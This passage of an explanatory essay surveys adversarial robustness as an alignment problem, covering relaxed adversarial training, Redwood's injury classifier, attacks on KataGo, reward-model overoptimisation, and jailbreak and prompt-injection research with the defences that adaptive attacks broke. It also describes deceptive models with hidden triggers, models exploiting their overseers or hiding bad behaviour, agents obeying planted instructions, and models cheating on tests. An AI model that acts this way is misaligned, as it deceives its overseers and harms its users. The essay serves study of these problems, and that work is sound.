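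One reader replied that these methods would reduce failures without giving a strong argument that none remained. Christiano called the proposals very difficult and thought that failure to solve the problem would cast serious doubt on whether machine learning systems could be aligned at all. He later applied worst-case reasoning to training algorithms. In *My research methodology*, he looked for algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in severe misalignment, whatever neural networks turn out to be like.

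### Describing a bad input without producing it

Evan Hubinger developed the first approach while working at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. His post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) starts from the limits of ordinary testing. Suppose a model has passed n tests without a failure and will then face m real inputs of the same kind. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the chance of at least one failure in use is:

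m / (n + m + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next million uses and about 1% over the next 10,000. The calculation also assumes that real inputs are just like the tests, and a deceptive model would try to exploit any difference between them.

In an example Hubinger takes from Christiano, a deceptive model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them before showing them to the model in training, and finding them is far beyond present methods. If someone published the factors after the model's release, the model would start to misbehave. A simpler trigger would be any date after training ends.

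In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe the input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on an input of that kind, perhaps by examining its internal workings, and training penalises the model if the answer is bad. Hubinger's version scores the risk as follows:

P(bad) ≈ maximum over α of P(α) × P(bad | α)

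- α is a description of an input.
- P(α) is the probability that an input in real use fits the description.
- P(bad | α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits.

If one input in ten million fits a description and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the score is equivalent to about 90 incidents in a billion uses. The formula is exact if the adversary can offer the description "any input at all", but then the overseer has to answer the original question. A narrower description helps because the overseer then knows what to look for.

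Some descriptions would make unfair tests because they assume the model fails. For example, no model could pass a test on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone". Christiano wanted to forbid such descriptions, while Hubinger's formula gives them little weight if the inputs they describe are very unlikely.

The overseer is the harder problem, because it needs transparency tools that a deceptive model can't fool. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is also an amplified version of the model it oversees, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own inspection. Hubinger later included relaxed adversarial training in several of the alignment proposals he compared in 2020. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, still listed as an open question whether even simple forms of it would work.

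### Redwood's injury experiment

Redwood first tried the unrelaxed version of adversarial training. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who led the work, explained it by dividing alignment into two problems, a division he credited to Christiano. The first is judging whether an action was good. The second, which Redwood studied, is avoiding rare catastrophes even when somebody can judge each action correctly.

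In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues studied an artificial catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce any injury to a character. A separate classifier blocked any proposed sentence that seemed to do so. A catastrophe was an injury that the classifier let through.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score, based on the gradient. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool suggested replacements, ranked by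 how much they lowered the score. After each round, the researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and trained a new classifier.

Redwood's paper uses "adversarial example" for any snippet describing an injury that the classifier misses, however the attacker made it. It cites the paper behind Google's bird-or-bicycle contest for this unrestricted sense. Christiano, who co-wrote that earlier paper, had proposed the Redwood project. A machine learning researcher who read the Redwood paper commented that it took "really long" to stop thinking of small changes whenever the term came up.

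The average time a contractor needed to find a failure roughly doubled:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

On a test set of 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. They missed so few largely because the threshold was very strict. The filter blocked any snippet that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still found the filtered stories as good as unfiltered ones.

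Doubling the attacker's time from 20 minutes is a modest gain. The researchers had wanted a system that never failed, as far as they could tell. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that they "fell well short of that target" and regretted the overly positive tone of their first announcement. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough to let it through.

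Ziegler gave several reasons for the shortfall. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before, so the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The researchers had also updated the classifier too rarely, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these particular attacks. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks had failed in a similar way, and he expected the problem to persist with far more capable systems.

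Ziegler's most important criticism was that the task mostly tested capability. A classifier that lets an injury through has usually misinterpreted the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers wouldn't learn much about alignment from that. He wanted future tasks in which a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is competent. Redwood had removed the limit on the attacker, but its experiment still measured mistakes, a kind of failure that Christiano had left out of his definition of alignment.

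Despite the result, Ziegler still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to avoiding catastrophic failures, and planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check. Outside critics wrote in 2023 that, as they understood it, Redwood had largely dropped the project.

### Opponents that beat superhuman players

The best evidence that such mistakes can persist as systems become more capable comes from games. In 2019 Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a game-playing agent by acting strangely in front of it. They trained opponents, which they called adversarial policies, against fixed agents in simulated contests between two-legged robots. One goalkeeper learned to crumple to the ground instead of blocking the ball, and the kicker facing it often fell over or failed to shoot. The attack resembles an adversarial example in its effect,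 but the attacker can't alter the agent's inputs directly and can use only moves that the game allows.

Gleave later co-founded FAR AI and, with Tony Wang and others, applied the method to KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. FAR AI reports that the team's adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go ought to favour the defender, since programs like KataGo train against opponents that are trying to beat them.

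Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions before each move. A later attack lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded. This attack won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than the roughly 2,000 that are enough for strongly superhuman play. Against two other Go programs, the same adversary won only about 3% of games without further training. A Go player on the team adapted the trick by hand and, after a few games, could often beat one of those programs, Leela Zero.

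Fixing the first weakness made KataGo harder to attack but didn't prevent attacks. The adversary needed as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time to win decisively against the original program and 6% against a hardened version. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tried training KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring attack, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and building a Go program on a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Superhuman average performance therefore doesn't guarantee even ordinary competence against someone searching for a weakness, although we can't tell from a board game how often a more general system would have the same problem.

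### Which overseers are at risk?

FAR AI used the Go results to argue that alignment methods should not assume robust components. Its main concern was the helper models that train or check another system, and less the capable system that outsiders might fool. In 2023 it rated the danger for five kinds of method, and described the ratings as subjective:

| Alignment method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
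|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Checking a finished system with transparency tools or attacks | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

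The first two methods are the most vulnerable to exploitation because the main system's reward is the helper's score, as with the learned rewards in the 2016 agenda. Imitation creates less pressure to exploit a helper because training rewards the system for matching examples. A tool that only inspects the finished system creates no direct pressure, but some pressure returns if engineers keep adjusting the training until the system passes.

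FAR AI also defined the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It put the chance of researchers solving it before AI transforms the world at 20%, afterwards at 45%, and never at 35%. Given these odds, it preferred "fault-tolerant" alignment, in which the overall method still works when one component is fooled. For instance, engineers might stop the main system from querying its checkers, or use very different kinds of checkers so that one trick doesn't fool them all.

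FAR AI acknowledged that many errors in a helper would do little harm. In its example, a self-driving car earns 1 point for arriving, earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers, and loses 10 for crashing. The stickers would make the car very annoying, but it would still have a strong incentive not to crash.

### What happens when a system optimises a reward model

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the first risk in the table directly, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

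They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- R is the improvement in the gold score.
- d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
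- α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain there is 1.25. At d = 5 the gain is zero, though the small reward model would score those answers higher than the ones at the peak.

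Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. The results are good evidence that a learned overseer becomes unreliable when a model is optimized against it, and that this can happen gradually enough for developers to stop in time. But the small reward models were fixed throughout, whereas a developer can collect new human judgements during training.

Theory also gives a reason not to expect a perfect reward model. Joar Skalse, with Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, formally defined reward hacking in 2022. They call a proxy reward unhackable if a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. If an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, this holds only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result does not measure how bad the hacking will be, so it is compatible with reward models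 that work well in practice.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same errors. This counts against a simple version of FAR AI's advice to use several checkers.

### Can human feedback repair the overseer?

A reader of FAR AI's post objected that training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, as long as people keep giving feedback. When the system finds an answer that the reward model overrates, people judging its answers rate that one lower, and developers train the reward model on their ratings. The reward model therefore has to be right only about the answers the current system is likely to give. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human judgements, and more capable models seem to need fewer. The reader added that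 developers also penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's errors.

One of the post's authors partly accepted this but thought the number of judgements might grow exponentially, because the repair process is itself a kind of adversarial training and adversarially trained models remain easy to attack. Teaching a system to do things no person can might also take far more training steps than people could supervise. But when the reader asked which concern mattered most, the author chose the harm from rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily, because later corrections might teach the system to hide it.

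The reader saw little danger in a system exploiting its reward model, because such a system would mostly produce useless work, and companies would notice early and have good reason to fix it. This argument is convincing for gibberish, which reward models for text do sometimes overrate, but less so for wrong answers that look right. A person who can't see the error will confirm the reward model's mistake instead of correcting it.

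They also disagreed about direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The reader thought it should remove the problem, while the author suspected it only hid the problem. Later evidence supports the author's view. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that with such methods, quality also falls as the model moves further from its starting point.

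The same reader pointed out an advantage of systems that remain easy to fool. If an AI system had secretly broken into its developer's servers, investigators might be able to trick it into revealing this. The author agreed that weaknesses in the main system, unlike those in the helpers, could be useful, but expected a sufficiently advanced system to fix its own.

### Do people have adversarial examples too?

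Every version of the repair argument ultimately relies on people to give the right answer. Wei Dai, who had suggested that human values might have something like adversarial examples, used this to question adversarial training as an alignment method. Adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and correct labels for whatever the attacker produces. Image researchers got both from the norm limit. Neither is available when the "attacker" is a powerful system searching every possible future for the one that scores best. Developers could ask people to rate those futures, but this would be slow, and people might be confidently wrong about situations unlike any they have known.

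There is some evidence that people can be fooled in this way. In experiments, small changes to an image have altered what people report seeing. FAR AI gives the more familiar example of cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives.

One person replied that Dai was wrong to compare people with image classifiers, which answer at a glance, because human vision alone would not cope well with very strange inputs either. People deal with unfamiliar situations by thinking them over, trying things out and telling others what they learned, so their robustness comes from their whole culture as much as from any one brain. The same person noted that image models become more like people as they get larger. One very large model relied on shape rather than texture in 87% of test cases, compared with 96% for people. Dai doubted that scale alone explained the change,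 and pointed out that other differences might remain after researchers had fixed this one.

The reply gives a good reason to think people are harder to fool when they have time to reflect and talk to each other. It is less reassuring about human feedback as developers usually collect it, from individuals who judge one answer after another. It also depends on the discussion staying honest, which is uncertain if the system being judged can take part.

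## Do attacks on language models bring the two problems together?

An attack on an image classifier makes it give a wrong answer, while an attack on a chatbot can make it give a useful answer that its developers trained it to withhold. Developers often call that training "alignment", so such an attack, if successful, undoes alignment in at least one common sense of the word.

Developers usually use human ratings to train a language model to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, email or file. A model that reads it on the user's behalf then follows those instructions instead of the user's.

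### Two papers from 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied methods from earlier research on adversarial examples to chatbots. They gave two reasons for studying adversarial examples: to defend against real attackers, and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case even if nobody is likely to attack it. They were mainly interested in the second.

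They tried two existing automated attacks on three language models. The attacker could choose up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase. At its best, the stronger attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training, and 61% against a version of LLaMA trained only to chat. It succeeded 8% of the time against Vicuna, which had some safety training.

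The attacks might have failed because they were weak rather than because safety training worked. To check, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely word, then tested whether the attacks could find such inputs. The stronger attack succeeded in 11% of cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

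Some chatbots also accept images, which are easier to attack because pixel values can change smoothly. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, made all four image-reading models tested produce the chosen phrases every time. The test was crude because it counted a phrase as toxic even if the model added that it was joking. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also work on chatbots.

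A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote. The attack appends a string of tokens to an unchanged harmful request. A computer searches for the string by using the gradient to pick promising changes and then testing them. The aim is only to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

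The researchers optimised one string against Vicuna and another against Llama 2, using 25 harmful requests for each. On 100 new requests, the Vicuna string succeeded 98% of the time and the Llama 2 string 84%. They also tried strings made with small open models on commercial chatbots, using 388 requests:

| Model | Request alone | With the added strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
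| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any of several strings worked, so the figures overstate how well a single string would do. Still, adversarial examples clearly transferred between language models, as they had between image classifiers in 2013. Zou and colleagues suggested that transfer to OpenAI's models was especially strong because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

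They explained in a footnote that they used "alignment" in the narrow sense of preventing harmful content. They thought their results would probably apply to other alignment goals but did not test any.

### Harder to define and to measure

An attack on an image classifier succeeded if a small enough change to the image produced the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models have neither a clear limit on the attacker nor a clear test of success. The paper develops the worry that Carlini, one of its co-authors, had expressed in his talk to alignment researchers.

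Any text might be an attack, but some apparent attacks should not count. If a user pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attackers can fool that judge too. A defence that used the same judge to filter its answers would get a perfect score by definition. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

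Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because some outputs are never acceptable, whereas a classifier must be able to use every label in the right context. That seems plausible for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, but less convincing for computer security, where the same analysis of a software flaw can help an attacker or the person fixing it.

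In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues warn that the field could repeat the old cycle of weak tests and broken defences. They define adversarial alignment as a model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone alters its input. Measuring this requires knowing what the objective was. For example, some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. A model never trained to avoid this will score badly, even if attacks don't change its behaviour.

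They recommend testing one type of harm at a time, on open models that others can examine. This would make results easier to compare, but, as in the image work, researchers would risk solving a convenient test while learning little about the wider problem.

### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that the old cycle had already returned. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence gave very different results:

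| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

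These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. Their study therefore shows that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a typical criminal would need.

The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attacks that took no account of the defence. Image researchers had learned to distrust both kinds of test by 2018. Algorithms find better attacks on image classifiers than people can, but a patient person may still break a language model defence that withstands every available algorithm. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected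 subset.

### Can a model reason its way out?

Adversarial training requires some idea of what the attacks will look like. OpenAI tested a defence that does not, which is to let the model reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used before answering. Zaremba had co-written the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples.

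In one experiment, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which an attacker had filled with text meant to make it answer "42". In another, it looked up a fact on a web page where an attacker had planted instructions to output a certain word. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The researchers had not trained the models on the attacks. Extra reasoning also generally improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate.

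Longer reasoning did not reliably help with harmful requests. Attackers often found wordings for which it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and human reviewers disagreed too. Zaremba and colleagues compared the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but still needs someone to write the law. Their result separates two problems that the word "jailbreak" covers. One is making a model follow a rule under attack, which resembles the old robustness problem. The other is deciding what the rule should be, which is closer to the alignment problem of specifying what people want.

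*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found similar benefits in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were visible, longer reasoning made the models less robust. In a hypothetical case where each step has an independent 1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one step does so is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance from training on attacked data. Reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it.

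### Filters around the model

Anthropic's main defence against the most dangerous jailbreaks uses separate models, called classifiers, to check what the user writes and what the chatbot answers, so it does not depend on the chatbot refusing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method. Developers write a "constitution" that sets out permitted and forbidden content, use it to generate artificial examples, and train the classifiers on them. When the forbidden content changes, they can generate new examples.

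The first system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computation. Attackers also found they could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or have the chatbot disguise its answer. These tricks often made the chatbot less capable. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% in one example and to 32% in another.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, they first screen exchanges with a probe, a classifier that needs very little computation because it uses calculations the chatbot has already made. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other misses.

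Anthropic paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would unlock eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk" jailbreak had to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% |
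| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The savings are clear, and the final system also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate it would block about 5,000 of every ten million requests, compared with 38,000 at the original rate. The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the earlier design, they would have expected to find about 3.7, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

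In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) soon did better with an automated attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Its only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each exchange, and it needs no gradient or library of earlier jailbreaks. The researchers believe it was the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a subject, against Constitutional Classifiers.

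*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the method on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The method evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. A well-resourced attacker can sometimes avoid the loss of capability that earlier tricks caused. Because the attack uses feedback from blocked requests, a company might still detect it by watching for accounts with many of them.

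FAR AI has estimated the cost of less specialised attacks. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly known techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search found none after more than $14,200 of spending. The difference shows that developers can make known attacks much harder, although Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable to new ones.

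### How laboratories classify the problem

AI laboratories mostly treat jailbreaks as a form of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues present their classifiers as protection against people seeking help with weapons, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also puts jailbreaks under misuse.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how seriously the US government took this risk. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company believed a jailbreak was the reason, and that it had to disable the model for every customer to comply. Researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic said weaker models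 could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

The dispute was about what an attacker could gain, which the industry also proposes to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing tools would work just as well. None of the four scores measures what the model was trying to do.

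Prompt injection fits better under agent security. Zaremba and colleagues point out that an agent that browses the web, sends email or changes code reads material from people its user has no reason to trust. If an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's message and forwards private email, it harms its own user. Nasr and colleagues likewise treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate problems.

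Some robustness work is still labelled as alignment. Anthropic's robustness team, for example, is part of its alignment science team. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* describes the company's defences for Fable 5 as a combination of model training, monitoring and smaller classifiers. Of these, only training is meant to change how the model behaves when nothing is filtering it.

### Is a jailbreak an alignment failure?

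The best argument that jailbreaks are an alignment problem is that a jailbroken model may have a wrong aim rather than be making a mistake. It may understand a request and carry it out competently, although its developers trained it not to. The attack by Zou and colleagues left the harmful request in plain words. The result also fits Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment as knowingly doing what the developer did not intend.

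Carlini and colleagues also argued that if a very capable system could cause an existential catastrophe, an attack that made it misaligned just once would be devastating, even if the system had behaved well in every earlier conversation.

One argument against combining the two problems is that whether a jailbreak is an alignment failure depends on whose wishes count. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system tries to do what its operator wants. A jailbroken chatbot meets that definition if the operator is the user, whose request is then at fault, but it looks misaligned if the operator is the developer. Prompt injection is less ambiguous because the agent stops serving either of them. Even then, the agent may have mistaken the planted text for its user's instructions, in which case it is still trying to do what the user wants.

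Misalignment can also occur without an attacker. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. The models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being prompted to. The institute cautioned that "cheating" did not necessarily mean an intention to deceive. A perfect defence against jailbreaks would not have stopped this, because nobody had tried to jailbreak the models.

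Conversely, a system with dangerous aims of its own might refuse every jailbreak, since obeying strangers would not serve those aims. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore not enough to show that a system is aligned. When the resistance comes from a filter, it is not evidence about the system's aims at all, because a filter can block harmful answers without changing the model that wrote them.

The case for calling a jailbreak an alignment problem is strongest when the model recognises that a request is harmful and complies anyway, and weaker when the attacker disguises the request. The household robot that threw away a passport took it back out of the bin once someone explained the mistake. A similar test for a jailbreak would be to reveal the disguise and see whether the model stops. This test is imperfect because an unreadable string might work by preventing the network from recognising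 a plainly worded request as harmful. From the outside, that would look the same as recognising the harm and ignoring it.

### What happens to the arguments of 2017?

OpenAI had pointed to adversarial examples as proof that simple systems already behave in ways nobody intended. Language models strengthen that argument because the unintended behaviour can do more harm. A fooled classifier produces a wrong label, while an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can send messages or alter files.

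The component argument has gained the most support. Nasr and colleagues had to guard against a version of Goodfellow's reward-model problem when they trained one language model to attack others, using automated scores as its reward. Automated graders are vulnerable both to adversarial examples and to reward hacking, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring. The classifiers that guard chatbots are also learned components, and the attack by Davies and colleagues searches for the classifiers' errors.

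The security argument lacked a realistic attacker in 2018, but it has one now. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try a jailbreak, and companies pay people to find them. But these attackers can write anything they like, so their existence does little to justify defences that cover only tiny alterations to an input. Chatbots that accept images are a partial exception, because the older attacks that alter pixels work on them, though attackers still don't need to keep the changes small.

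Jailbreaks have an advantage over altered photographs as a practice problem, because they concern behaviour that developers deliberately tried to train into a system. But they lack the clear measure of success that first made photographs attractive. The image work's advice on testing has carried over best, especially the advice that the attack should come after the defence and take account of how the defence works.
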